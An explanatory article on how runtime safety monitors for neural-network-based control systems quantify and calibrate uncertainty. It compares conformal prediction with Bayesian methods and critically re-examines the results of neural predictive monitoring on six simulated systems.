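# How runtime monitors that predict neural network behaviour quantify and calibrate their uncertainty

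## What these monitors predict and what calibrated uncertainty means

A runtime monitor is a program that observes a running system and checks or predicts whether it is behaving acceptably. Engineers attach monitors to aircraft, cars, robots and medical devices because testing beforehand cannot cover every situation these machines will meet. If a monitor predicts a problem early enough, a simpler controller can take over or a pilot can abort a manoeuvre. But the monitor may miss a failure, or raise so many false alarms that operators ignore them. Anyone who relies on it therefore needs a measure of how uncertain its predictions are, and evidence that this measure matches what happens in practice.

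Uncertainty measures come from two statistical traditions. Frequentist methods treat the unknown quantity as fixed and measure uncertainty by how often a procedure would err over many repetitions. The most common one in work on monitors is conformal prediction, which uses a predictor's errors on held-out data to build intervals that contain the true value at a guaranteed average rate. Bayesian methods put a probability distribution over the unknown quantity and update it with data. A Bayesian neural network has a distribution over its weights (the numbers adjusted during training), so it produces a distribution of predictions.

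### A taxiing aircraft and its backup

In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) simulated an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi down a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line based on the images, and a controller steers with those estimates. The network was trained only on images from clear mornings. In each of 20 runs, the weather starts clear and the estimates are good enough to steer by. Rain starts after 20 seconds, the estimates immediately get worse, and the aircraft runs off the runway in every run.

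The monitor computes an anomaly score from the sensor stream at every time step. A higher score means less confidence in the network's estimate. When the score is high enough, the monitor raises an alarm and control passes to a fallback that ignores the network and uses only measurements that stay reliable, such as the aircraft's own speed reading.

A fallback can also be dangerous, such as landing when a drone loses its vision above a busy road. Sinha and colleagues therefore use model predictive control (the MPC of the title), in which the controller plans several steps ahead, executes the first and plans again. They allow only steps from which a safe fallback still exists. In a simulated road crossing, a drone without this restriction landed in the forbidden strip when its vision failed. The restricted drone slowed down and crossed only once it had a plan for reaching the far side.

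### Watched networks and predicting networks

In the taxiing example, the monitor watches the neural network and needs only a score and an alarm rule. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes another monitor of this kind. The monitor watches a system with a learned control policy and a learned barrier function, whose behaviour along a run is supposed to certify that the system stays inside a safe set. It accumulates statistical evidence against that certificate during the run and ends the episode when the evidence crosses a boundary.

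The literature uses the same vocabulary for a different arrangement, in which a neural network inside the monitor makes the predictions. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2023) is a tutorial on this approach. The monitored system may contain no learned components; the tutorial's running example is a point that moves across a plane and steers round two obstacles. A model checker, a program that checks whether a system's possible futures satisfy a requirement, could determine whether the current state leads to a collision, but it is usually too slow to run during operation. Cairoli and colleagues therefore run it offline on a large sample of states and train a network to reproduce its verdicts. In operation, one pass through the network replaces the checker. A warning can then trigger a switch to a failsafe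 mode, as in the Simplex architecture, which pairs a capable controller with a simpler and more trusted one.

This difference affects how easy it is to get calibration data. Calibrating a monitor that watches a network requires collecting cases in which that network failed, and these may be scarce. When the network is itself the predictor, the monitor is calibrated against its own errors, and the model checker can label as many examples as computing time allows, although the labels are only as good as its model of the system.

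A neural network that makes predictions can also be monitored itself. Cairoli and colleagues add a rejection rule, learned from examples, that flags their network's less trustworthy predictions. Some monitors contain no neural network. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that warns a test pilot 0.25 seconds before an aircraft exceeds a limit, using a linear forecast and a comparison with the nearest recorded cases. The calibration arithmetic would be the same if a neural network replaced the linear forecast.

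### What a monitor can predict

The simplest prediction target is a label, safe or unsafe, within some time horizon. In the flight-test monitor, a run counts as unsafe when sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g. A label doesn't show how close a run was to the boundary between safe and unsafe, so many monitors predict requirement robustness, a signed number that measures how much a run satisfies (positive) or violates (negative) a stated requirement.

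Cairoli and colleagues compute this number from requirements in Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time. For the requirement "always stay more than 2 metres from the obstacle", the margin at each moment is the distance minus 2, and the robustness of a run is its smallest margin. A run in which the vehicle's closest approach is 2.5 metres has a robustness of +0.5, and one in which it comes within 1.7 metres has a robustness of −0.3. With two obstacles, the margin at each moment is the smaller of the two. If the system behaves randomly, a single starting state leads to a distribution of robustness values, and the monitor has to predict features of that distribution, such as its lower quantiles.

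Input robustness is the degree to which a network's output stays correct or unchanged when its input is perturbed or its data shift. The runway network estimates well under a clear sky and badly in rain, so its input robustness to that change of weather is poor. People probably confuse input robustness with requirement robustness because both terms describe tolerance of disturbance, but requirement robustness concerns the path of the whole system, while input robustness concerns one component's mapping from inputs to outputs. A system can have one without the other. In the rain runs, the estimates go wrong as soon as the rain starts, while the aircraft is still on the runway with a positive margin to the edge. Conversely, a network that rain does not affect can serve a badly tuned controller that steers off the runway.

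A monitor may also predict the chance that the network it watches errs on the current input. Classifiers usually end in a softmax, a function that turns raw scores into positive numbers that sum to one. These numbers look like probabilities, but they need to be checked before a monitor uses them to estimate the chance of error. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani, 2024) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that receives a picture of a cactus. Its two outputs must still sum to one, and it may return 0.15 for "cat" and 0.85 for "dog". The 0.85 does not show that the picture resembles neither animal. The review also cites work in which softmax scores pick out unfamiliar inputs reasonably well for deep networks on data with little noise.

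### Confidence and credible intervals for a failure rate

Suppose a robot completes 300 independent trials without a failure. How high might its true failure rate $p$ still be?

The frequentist answer treats $p$ as a fixed number. The chance of 300 clean trials is $(1-p)^{300}$, and the exact 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.99\%.$$

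The 95% describes the procedure. If many teams each ran 300 trials and computed their bounds this way, at least 95% of the bounds would lie above the true rate. The 95% is not the probability that this particular robot's rate is below 0.99%, which frequentist methods cannot provide.

A Bayesian analysis does give a probability that $p$ lies below a bound, but it requires a prior, a distribution over $p$ representing what was known before the trials. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) gives the standard update for success-or-failure data, in which a Beta($a$, $b$) prior becomes a Beta($a+k$, $b+N-k$) posterior after $k$ failures in $N$ trials. A uniform prior, which treats every failure rate as equally plausible, is Beta(1, 1). After 300 clean trials it becomes Beta(1, 301), and 95% of that distribution lies below 0.99%. The credible bound and the confidence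 bound therefore nearly coincide here, even though they mean different things.

An engineer who expected about one failure in a thousand might use the prior Beta(1, 999). The same 300 failure-free trials then give Beta(1, 1299), with a 95% upper bound of about 0.23%. The bound was already 0.30% before any trials, so the trials lowered it by only 0.07 percentage points, and the low bound comes mostly from the prior.

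The tighter bound reflects pooled evidence if the prior summarises a thousand earlier trials of the same robot, but it is optimistic if the prior is only a hopeful guess. If the true failure rate were 0.5%, the "95%" bound from the Beta(1, 999) prior would lie above it in only about 19% of repeated batches of 300 trials. Haußmann and colleagues note that credible intervals do not in general have the frequentist success rate their label suggests, although they converge with confidence intervals as data accumulate if the model is correct. For rare failures, however, data are scarce.

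### Split conformal prediction

A failure-rate bound concerns one fixed number. A monitor that predicts a margin needs an interval for the next case, and a new one every fraction of a second. The usual recipe is split conformal prediction, which Haußmann and colleagues set out in five steps. Here it is with 99 calibration examples and a 90% target:

1. Divide the labelled data into a training set and a calibration set, the held-out examples that will fix the interval's width.
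2. Train the network $f$ on the training set alone.
3. Choose a score for how wrong a prediction is. For a margin $y$ the natural choice is the absolute error $|y - f(x)|$.
4. Compute the 99 errors on the calibration set and sort them. Take the error at position $\lceil (99+1) \times 0.9 \rceil = 90$, the 90th smallest (equally, the 10th largest), and call it $q$.
5. For a new input $x_*$, report the interval from $f(x_*) - q$ to $f(x_*) + q$.

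If $q$ is 0.4 metres and the network predicts a margin of 1.1 metres, the interval runs from 0.7 to 1.5 metres, and a cautious monitor need not raise an alarm. If the predicted margin is 0.3 metres, the interval runs from −0.1 to 0.7 metres, which includes violations, so a cautious monitor would raise one. For a safe/unsafe label, the same ranking gives a p-value for each label instead of an interval.

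The recipe assumes exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration and deployment examples would not change their joint probability. If every ordering of the 99 calibration errors and the new one is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. Feldman and colleagues state the general result that a new score is at most the $k$-th smallest of $N$ calibration scores with probability at least $k/(N+1)$, and exactly $k/(N+1)$ if there are no ties. The argument does not require normally distributed errors or an accurate network. An inaccurate network has large calibration errors, so its intervals are wide, but they still contain the true value 90% of the time.

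The guarantee needs at least 9 calibration errors to give a finite interval at 90%, and at least 99 at 99%. It is an average over both calibration sets and new cases. With a 90% target and one particular set of 99 independent errors, the true success rate will commonly fall between about 87% and 93%.

Monitors strain the exchangeability assumption more than most applications do. Successive time steps of one run depend on each other, and Cairoli and colleagues warn that sequences cut from a run with a sliding window violate it. Sinha and colleagues get round this by treating the whole run as the unit. They take a single moment from each calibration run, the first at which the network's error exceeds a tolerance they have chosen. The runs are independent of each other, so these moments are too. If $|\mathcal{A}|$ calibration runs contain such a fault and the designer sets a risk level $\delta$,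 the chance that the monitor stays silent up to and including the first fault of a faulty run is at most

$$\delta + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|+1} + \mathrm{TV}.$$

The last term is the total variation distance, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the distribution of faults in deployment has moved from the distribution in the calibration runs. With $\delta$ at 5% and 99 recorded faults, the bound is 6% plus this distance. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot bound the distance tightly without further assumptions. Calibration runs in rain therefore support a guarantee for similar rain but offer little for snow.

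A guarantee may also cover only one kind of error. The flight-test monitor is calibrated only on unsafe runs, using one observation from each, taken 0.25 seconds before the run reaches the limit. This calibration bounds the share of unsafe runs without a timely warning. Feldman and colleagues repeated it on ten simulated data sets of 50 unsafe runs and tested on 500 trajectories, and the share of missed warnings stayed below the chosen level. The guarantee does not cover false alarms, which the team could only measure. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* bounds false alarms instead. As long as the learned barrier satisfies its defining condition, the probability of any alarm within an episode stays below a set level, no matter when the episode ends. A designer who wants to control both errors has to assess the effects of the unbounded one separately.

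### Bayesian neural networks and their approximations

The Bayesian recipe for a network has the same parts as the failure-rate calculation, with the single number $p$ replaced by all the network's weights $\theta$. One chooses a prior $p(\theta)$, often a normal distribution around zero for each weight. The training data $\mathcal{D}$ turn it into a posterior $p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})$, which gives more probability to weights that fit the data well. To predict the outcome $y_*$ for a new input $x_*$, one averages the predictions of all possible networks, each with its posterior weight:

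$$p(y_* \mid x_*, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y_* \mid x_*, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\theta.$$

This is the predictive distribution, and a monitor can read an interval or a probability of violation directly from it. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a sizeable network, so every method in practical use approximates it.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo comes closest to the true posterior over the weights. It treats the weights as the position of a particle, gives the particle a random push, simulates its motion over a landscape whose valleys are the probable weights, and then accepts or rejects its final position. The accepted positions form a sample from the posterior. Given enough samples, the method is exact, and Haußmann and colleagues use it as their gold standard, but each move takes many passes over the whole data set.

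Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. It starts with a simple family of distributions, typically an independent normal distribution for each weight, and searches for the member closest to the posterior. This method scales to large networks but is biased, because the true posterior almost never belongs to that family and the fitted distribution tends to cover one peak of the posterior and miss the others.

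Monte Carlo dropout takes even less computation. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of the network. Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching units off at prediction time, repeats the prediction perhaps fifty times, and uses the spread of the answers as the uncertainty. It works on an ordinary network that already uses dropout, but the spread depends on the dropout rate, which the designer sets.

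Deep ensembles are related to Bayesian methods, but researchers dispute whether they are Bayesian themselves. The designer trains several networks separately, from different random starting weights, and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. The case for calling them Bayesian is that the members probably settle on different peaks of the posterior, which variational inference misses. However, nothing in the procedure makes the number of members near a peak match that peak's posterior probability, and the members may all converge on similar functions and agree without good reason. Repulsive ensembles penalise similarity between members during training, and in an idealised derivation their members behave like a sample from the posterior.

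Cairoli and colleagues point out that Bayesian uncertainty carries no guarantee by itself, because it depends on the prior and on approximate inference. Unlike the basic conformal method, however, it separates two sources of uncertainty. The variance of the predictive distribution is the sum of the average noise that the sampled networks predict and the variance between their central predictions. The first term is called aleatoric uncertainty and comes from noise in the data. The second is called epistemic uncertainty and comes from gaps in what the model has learned. For example, gusts of wind that push a drone about are noise, which more training data will not reduce. If the network has never been trained on images of rain, its uncertainty in rain is epistemic, and adding such images would reduce it.

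The boundary between uncertainty from noise and uncertainty from missing data depends on the model. Fakour and colleagues give an example in which two classes overlap when the model receives one measurement per example, so the uncertainty looks like noise. Adding a second measurement separates the classes but spreads the examples over a larger space with more empty regions, so part of the uncertainty that looked like noise now comes from missing data.

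### Coverage, width and calibration

Coverage is the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the predicted set or interval. A 90% interval method has correct coverage if that share is 90%. High coverage is easy to get, since an interval from minus infinity to infinity always contains the true value, so any report of coverage should also give the interval width. The wider a monitor's interval around a predicted margin, the more often it includes zero and the more often a cautious rule raises an alarm on a safe run.

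The conformal guarantee applies to average coverage. Suppose one run in ten takes place in rain. Intervals that succeed in 96% of dry runs and 36% of wet ones have an average coverage of 90%, despite failing in most wet runs. An operator would prefer 90% coverage for every input, but Haußmann and colleagues note that no method can provide this in full generality without assumptions about the data. Designers can instead aim for coverage within each of a few groups, which they can achieve by calibrating on each group separately. The taxiing and flight-test monitors in effect do this when they calibrate on failures alone.

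The five-step recipe above gives every input an interval of the same width, $2q$, so another partial remedy is to let the width vary. Fakour and colleagues praise conformal intervals for being wide where predictions are poor, in contrast to a single standard error for all inputs, but only the adaptive variants have this property. Cairoli and colleagues describe a normalised variant that divides each calibration error by an estimate $u(x)$ of how hard that input is to predict, finds $q$ from the scaled errors, and reports $f(x_*) \pm q \cdot u(x_*)$. The spread of a Bayesian network's predictions can serve as $u$. Average coverage then holds however poor the Bayesian approximation is, and a good approximation makes the intervals wider for inputs that are harder to predict.

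In the strict sense, a monitor is calibrated if failure follows in 20% of the cases where it gives a 20% chance of failure. The same match must hold for every other probability it gives, whereas coverage checks only one level at a time. A monitor can be perfectly calibrated and still be no help in telling a good run from a bad one, as when 2% of runs fail and it outputs 2% before every run.

Expected calibration error is a common summary of how well confidence matches accuracy. It is computed by sorting predictions into bins by stated confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Haußmann and colleagues computed it for several methods on a small artificial problem with two interlocking classes. A single ordinary network had an error of 0.066, a plain ensemble of ten 0.052, a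 repulsive ensemble 0.041, and both variational inference and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo 0.032. Theory would suggest this order, but the standard deviations over ten repetitions range from 0.009 to 0.024, so the results of neighbouring methods overlap. A two-dimensional artificial problem is also weak evidence about networks that process camera images.

Their regression experiment is more relevant to monitors. They fitted four methods to data from a limited range of inputs: a conformal interval around a network, a Bayesian network, a repulsive ensemble, and a Gaussian process (a Bayesian model that places its prior directly on functions). All four came close to their stated coverage on test points from the same range, but clearly missed it when the test set included points outside that range. Conformal prediction missed it because its calibration errors had all come from inside the range.

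## Conformal and Bayesian versions of neural predictive monitoring compared

In *Neural predictive monitoring and a comparison of frequentist and Bayesian approaches*, Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues (2021) built a conformal and a Bayesian version of the same runtime monitor and tested both on six simulated systems. In neural predictive monitoring, described earlier, a network learns to reproduce a model checker's verdicts, here on whether the system can reach an unsafe state within a fixed time. A second classifier uses a measure of the network's uncertainty to accept or reject each prediction. After a rejection, the system can switch to a failsafe mode or run a slow model checker.

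A designer can train the rejection rule on missed dangers alone, but the 2021 experiments count missed dangers and false alarms together.

### Credibility and confidence

The conformal version uses an ordinary network, which gives each state likelihoods for the labels "safe" and "unsafe" that sum to one. A label's score is one minus its likelihood. A simulator or model checker provides the correct label for each state in the calibration set, and the monitor's designer computes that label's score. The score is near zero where the network predicted the correct label with high confidence, and above 0.5 where it predicted the wrong label.

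Nobody knows the correct label of a new state, so the monitor computes a score for both labels. It turns each score into a p-value, which is the share of scores at least as large, with the new state itself added to the count:

$$p = \frac{\text{number of calibration scores at least as large} + 1}{\text{number of calibration scores} + 1}.$$

Suppose there are 999 calibration scores, and the network gives a new state a likelihood of 0.93 for "safe" and 0.07 for "unsafe". The predicted label, "safe", has a score of 0.07. If 120 calibration scores are at least that large, its p-value is 121/1000, or 0.121. The label "unsafe" has a score of 0.93. If only 4 calibration scores are at least that large, its p-value is 5/1000, or 0.005. (Bortolussi and colleagues also break ties at random, which this example leaves out.)

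Credibility is the p-value of the predicted label, here 0.121. Low credibility means even the predicted label fits poorly compared with the calibration set. Confidence is one minus the p-value of the other label, here 0.995. Low confidence means the other label is also plausible.

Confidence and credibility both come from the conformal prediction set, which contains every label whose p-value exceeds the chosen error level. In the example, the set contains both labels at an error level of 0.1%, only "safe" at 1%, and no labels at 20%. It contains exactly one label at every error level from 0.5% up to 12.1%, and this range is wider when confidence and credibility are high.

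### Why confidence is not the chance of being right

As defined, confidence is not the probability that the prediction is correct, although Bortolussi and colleagues informally describe it that way. Suppose the 4 large scores in the example come from the only 4 calibration states that the network got wrong. For any new state, the label that the network does not predict has a score of at least 0.5, and only misclassified calibration states have scores that large. At most 4 calibration scores can therefore equal or exceed it, so confidence never falls below 0.995, even for a state on which the network is split 51 to 49.

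The chance of error depends on how the network does on similar states. Suppose 20 calibration states had a top likelihood close to 0.93, and all 4 errors are among them. The network was then wrong on a fifth of these states, so a sensible estimate of its chance of being right is 80%. Confidence is so much higher because it is calculated by comparing the new state with the whole calibration set, most of which is easy.

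The error level of the prediction sets does not bound the error rate among accepted predictions either. Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues, in *Conformal Predictions for Hybrid System State Classification*, an earlier paper, studied a monitor that accepts a prediction only when the set contains exactly one label. A set with both labels is never wrong and an empty set is always wrong. With an overall error level $\varepsilon$, the expected error rate among single-label sets is therefore

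$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \frac{\varepsilon - P(\text{empty})}{P(\text{single})}.$$

When no set is empty and half the sets contain both labels, an error level of 1% means that 2% of accepted predictions are wrong, because all the errors fall in the accepted half. On three systems with 30,000 test states in total, this monitor rejected 43 of the network's 44 errors and between about 0.5% and 5% of all states.

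The same paper compares confidence and credibility with a simpler measure, the difference between the network's two likelihoods. In the plots, errors stand out more clearly on the conformal measures. But confidence and credibility never fall when the likelihood of the predicted label rises, so any cut-off on confidence rejects the same states as some cut-off on the likelihood, apart from ties. The conformal measures add no information to the network's output, and their advantage in the plots is probably one of scale. An accurate network's likelihoods cluster near 1, and ranking them against the calibration set spreads them out, which makes a good cut-off easier to find.

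This also limits what credibility can detect. If the network is wrongly confident about an unfamiliar state, the predicted label's score is close to zero and credibility is high, even though Bortolussi and colleagues describe credibility as a sign of whether a state comes from the training distribution.

### The Bayesian mean and variance

*Bayesian neural predictive monitoring* (2020) introduced the Bayesian version. The 2021 comparison tested it with two ways of approximating the posterior, variational inference and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The monitor draws 100 sets of weights from the approximate posterior and runs the network once with each. It uses the mean and variance of the 100 outputs to measure uncertainty.

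Suppose 100 networks give a mean likelihood of 0.7 for "unsafe". If all of them return 0.7, the variance is zero. If 70 return 1 and 30 return 0, the variance is 0.21 because the networks disagree about this state. An ordinary network could return 0.7 in either situation, so the Bayesian mean and variance contain information that conformal confidence and credibility cannot.

### Learning when to reject

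Both versions learn their rejection rule from held-out states on which the network's errors are known. These errors are rare. A network that is 99.7% accurate makes about 18 errors on 6,000 held-out states, and a rule that never rejected a prediction would be right 99.7% of the time without detecting any of them.

The conformal version uses a support vector classifier to separate correct predictions from wrong ones. Each prediction is a point given by its confidence and credibility, and the classifier looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the two groups. When Bortolussi and colleagues compute these values for a calibration state, they leave out that state's own score so that it is not compared with itself. Because far fewer predictions are wrong than correct, they penalize the classifier's two kinds of mistake differently. If $n$ of $q$ held-out predictions are wrong, the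 penalty is $rq/2n$ for failing to reject an error and $q/2r(q-n)$ for rejecting a correct prediction. With 18 errors in 6,000 predictions and $r = 1$, these penalties are about 167 and 0.5. Raising $r$ makes the rule stricter.

*Neural Predictive Monitoring*, an earlier conformal-only paper by Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues, used a simpler rule. The method learned one pair of confidence and credibility cut-offs for false alarms and another for missed dangers, then rejected any prediction that fell below the stricter cut-off on either measure. This rule is easier to interpret than a curved boundary, but it does not allow much higher credibility to make up for slightly lower confidence.

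The Bayesian version uses a Gaussian process classifier, which takes the mean and variance and returns a probability that the prediction is wrong. The monitor rejects the prediction if this probability exceeds a threshold. Bortolussi and colleagues choose the threshold that maximises the monitor's detection rate minus the share of correct predictions that it rejects. With $r = 1$, the support vector penalties weight the two mistakes in the same proportion, so the two rules have nearly the same objective.

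### Results on six simulated systems

The six systems and their unsafe conditions are:

- an inverted pendulum on a cart, which must stay within 45 degrees of vertical;
- an artificial pancreas, which must keep blood glucose above 3.9 mmol/L;
- a cruise controller, which must not let the car fall 1 m/s or more below its set speed;
- three connected water tanks, whose levels must stay within a safe band;
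- a helicopter with 29 state variables, which must stay above the ground;
- a model of a spiking neuron, whose voltage must not undershoot its resting range.

Bortolussi and colleagues generated 20,000 labelled states for each system, or 100,000 for the helicopter. They used about 70% for training and 30% for calibration and learning the rejection rule, and tested on another 10,000 states. All networks had three hidden layers of ten units each. The results are averages over five runs, each with a new split of the data and a newly trained network.

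In the table, each cell gives the conformal version, then variational inference, then Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

| System | Network errors in 10,000 states | Detection rate (%) | Rejection rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 45 / 28 / 97 | 100 / 83.8 / 96.7 | 5.4 / 1.5 / 9.7 |
| Artificial pancreas | 36 / 70 / 165 | 100 / 97.2 / 96.7 | 5.0 / 5.4 / 9.3 |
| Cruise controller | 12 / 75 / 184 | 100 / 91.2 / 98.0 | 3.6 / 3.7 / 7.8 |
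| Water tanks | 19 / 42 / 187 | 100 / 74.9 / 93.3 | 4.4 / 1.1 / 6.6 |
| Helicopter | 57 / 263 / 234 | 97.2 / 84.2 / 91.6 | 6.1 / 13.6 / 16.0 |
| Spiking neuron | 21 / 153 / 131 | 100 / 85.8 / 99.2 | 4.0 / 6.0 / 21.8 |
| Average | 32 / 105 / 166 | 99.5 / 86.2 / 95.9 | 4.7 / 5.2 / 11.9 |

For Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the paper's text gives average detection and rejection rates of 95.27% and 9.87%. These differ from the averages of the paper's table, but they match the averages for the five systems other than the spiking neuron, on which this version rejected more than a fifth of all states. The text also gives Bayesian detection rates of at least 85% on every system, but the table has three lower values for variational inference, the lowest being 74.9% on the water tanks.

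The number of wrong predictions that the monitor accepts matters most for safety. Multiplying each version's error count by the share of errors that its rejection rule missed gives about 2 accepted errors in 60,000 test states for the conformal version, 87 for variational inference and 45 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The conformal version accepts so few errors by rejecting many predictions, of which about 14 in every 15 are correct.

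The conformal monitor is also faster. It takes 1.4 to 4 milliseconds per state, compared with 13 to 31 for variational inference and about 8 to 15 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, because the Bayesian versions run the network 100 times.

### Does the conformal version win on every measure?

Bortolussi and colleagues conclude that the frequentist (conformal) approach "empirically outperforms the Bayesian one on all relevant metrics." This is right for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, since the conformal version has fewer network errors, a higher detection rate and a lower rejection rate on all six systems. It beats variational inference on all three measures on four of the six.

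The pendulum and the water tanks are exceptions. On the pendulum, the variational network makes fewer errors (28 against 45), and its rule rejects 1.5% of states, compared with 5.4% for the conformal rule. On the water tanks, the conformal rule rejects 440 of 10,000 states and accepts no errors, while the variational rule rejects 106 and accepts about 10 errors. The variational rule's lower detection rates on these systems may partly reflect its greater leniency. If each rejection triggers an emergency landing, an operator might reasonably choose the variational rule.

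A fair comparison would vary both thresholds and plot detection against rejection, which Bortolussi and colleagues do not do. But leniency probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the variational version does worse even by the criterion its Gaussian process threshold was meant to maximise. That criterion is the detection rate minus the share of correct predictions rejected. On the test states, it is 0.74 for variational inference and 0.96 for the conformal version on the water tanks, and 0.83 and 0.95 on the pendulum.

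The cause of the difference is harder to identify because the network, the uncertainty measure and the rejection rule all change between versions. The paper suggests that accumulated approximations may be responsible. The posterior is approximate, summarising it by its mean and variance discards information, and the Gaussian process classifier adds another approximation. This is plausible, but the Bayesian networks make three to five times as many errors on average before any rejection rule is applied, and better error detection could not remove that disadvantage.

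Even the part of the gap due to the network may depend on training details. In a preliminary test in the same paper, the variational network was 99.32% accurate on the helicopter and the ordinary network 98.33%. In the main comparison, the ordinary network did better, with 99.43% against 97.37% for the variational one. To find out which part matters, one could attach a support vector rule to the Bayesian mean and variance, or calibrate the Bayesian network's outputs conformally.

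Some of the detection rates rest on very few errors. On the cruise controller, the conformal rule detected every error, but there were only 12 per run on average. By the same calculation as for the robot's failure rate, 12 detections in 12 independent trials are compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 78%. Five runs provide more evidence than one, but they do not amount to 60 independent trials because they share a test set and much of their training data. Pooling the five systems with perfect detection gives 133 detections out of 133 errors and a lower bound of about 98%, if the true rate is the same on all five. The conformal rule's high average is therefore better supported than its 100% on any single system.

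Bortolussi and colleagues measure how well each version separates wrong predictions from correct ones. A badly calibrated uncertainty measure can do this well if it ranks the states correctly, so the results do not show whether either version is well calibrated. The experiments do not test whether the Bayesian network's probabilities match observed frequencies, or whether its 90% prediction sets would contain the correct label 90% of the time. The coverage of the conformal sets is not reported either.

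### Retraining on rejected states

Bortolussi and colleagues also use the rejection rule to choose new training data, a procedure known as active learning. They draw a large pool of random states, keep those whose predictions the rule rejects, and get correct labels for them. They add these states to the training and calibration sets in the original proportions and retrain both the network and the rule. Labelling is the slow step. For the water tanks, the solver that checks whether an unsafe state is reachable takes about four minutes per 100 states, so it makes sense to label only states where the network is unreliable.

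The conformal version needs an extra step before new training data is selected. When a network is accurate, nearly all calibration scores are close to zero, so a tiny change in a new state's score can change its credibility a lot. Two networks trained on the same data can then give very different credibilities to the same correctly classified state, and the rejection rule rejects too many states. To make the rule more stable, Bortolussi and colleagues temporarily add a batch of rejected states, which have larger scores, to the calibration set and relearn the rule.

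The best evidence that active learning works comes from the conformal-only *Neural Predictive Monitoring*, which reports averages over five runs for each of five systems. One round of active learning reduced the rejection rate from 5.68% to 1.16% on the spiking neuron and from 9.88% to 2.74% on the helicopter. Adding the same number of randomly chosen states reduced it only to 3.91% and 7.21%. Across all five systems, the network's errors fell from about 208 to 49 in 50,000 test states.

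The detection rate fell slightly at the same time, from 99.0% to 97.2%, but the average number of accepted errors also fell, from 2.0 to 1.4. A better network makes fewer errors, and the ones that remain may be harder to detect. Detection rates from before and after retraining are therefore hard to compare without the error counts.

The 2021 paper reports retraining results from only one run per system. After retraining, variational inference improved to an average detection rate of 91.9% and a rejection rate of 2.4%. For Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, according to the text, detection fell from 95.27% to 91.68% while accuracy rose. However, 91.68% matches the average of only four systems. Including the helicopter, where detection after retraining was 73.0%, and the spiking neuron lowers the average to about 88%.

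Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did much worse on the water tanks when the added states were chosen at random. Before retraining, the network was 97.50% accurate and the rule detected 96.80% of its errors. With more data but the same hyperparameters (settings such as the prior and the sampler's parameters), accuracy fell to 91.86% and detection to 52.58%. The rule therefore missed 386 errors in 10,000 states, compared with 8 before. Retuning the hyperparameters for the larger data set raised accuracy to 98.59% and detection to 96.45%, with a rejection rate of 3.63%.

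The paper suggests that the added data may have come from a different distribution, which made the old settings unsuitable. Whatever the cause, this is a serious practical drawback, because a team that retrains its monitor regularly would have to retune and retest it each time. The ordinary networks used the same initial settings on every system. The result after retuning also shows that the settings caused the failure, not a basic limit of the Bayesian method.

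### Does the guarantee survive in deployment?

Conformal coverage depends on the calibration states being exchangeable with the states met in operation. Active learning breaks this condition by adding rejected states, which are harder than typical ones, to the calibration set. Both *Neural Predictive Monitoring* and the 2021 comparison maintain that the procedure preserves conformal prediction's statistical soundness because the additions to the training and calibration sets come from the same distribution. But the guarantee does not require those two sets to resemble each other.

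In their follow-up on noisy and incomplete measurements, *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability*, Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2021) acknowledge that the theoretical guarantees "are lost" after active learning. They tested coverage on states from the original distribution, with a target of 95%. For one design of the monitor, coverage rose after active learning from 94.97% to 97.69% on the helicopter and from 96.60% to 99.66% on the water tanks.

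Cairoli and colleagues attribute the increase to a more accurate network, and the share of prediction sets with exactly one label did rise as well. Adding hard states to the calibration set probably also contributed, since their larger scores raise the p-values of new states, so the prediction sets include more labels. Too much coverage is safer than too little. But if even harder states occurred in operation than the enriched calibration set contains, coverage could fall below 95%, and the theory does not limit how far.

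Coverage of 95% is a weak test for such accurate networks. In the helicopter example before active learning, the network classified 99.84% of states correctly, but the prediction sets contained the correct label for only 94.97%. The share of sets with a single label was also 94.97%. The remaining sets must have been empty, because sets with both labels cannot occur at this error level when the network's error rate is far below 5%. The method therefore reached its target by giving no answer on about 5% of states, nearly all of which the network had classified correctly. A designer who wants to learn about the 0.16% of wrong predictions has to use a much smaller error level, which requires many more calibration examples.

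The learned rejection rule has no coverage guarantee either, because the support vector classifier is a separate model that can make mistakes. In the 2021 paper, Bortolussi and colleagues addressed this by applying conformal prediction to the rule. The labels are then "accept" and "reject", and the monitor rejects a prediction only if "reject" is the sole label in the prediction set. They calibrated separately on correct and wrong predictions, because errors are rare and would barely affect an average over both.

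With a suitable error level, this detected as many errors as the initial rule with fewer rejections. The best levels were 3% for the helicopter and 5.7% for the artificial pancreas. These levels came from comparing results across levels, so a designer would need fresh data to confirm the reduction in rejections. Calibrating the rule also requires held-out examples of the network's errors, which become scarcer as the network improves.

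Even without active learning, the sampled states can be distributed differently from those met in deployment. Bortolussi and colleagues drew their states either uniformly or to balance safe and unsafe ones. A real helicopter spends most of its time in a small part of its state space, and the states it visits depend on the pilot and the weather. A detection rate measured on uniformly drawn states may therefore be too high or too low for an actual flight.

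### Noise and incomplete measurements

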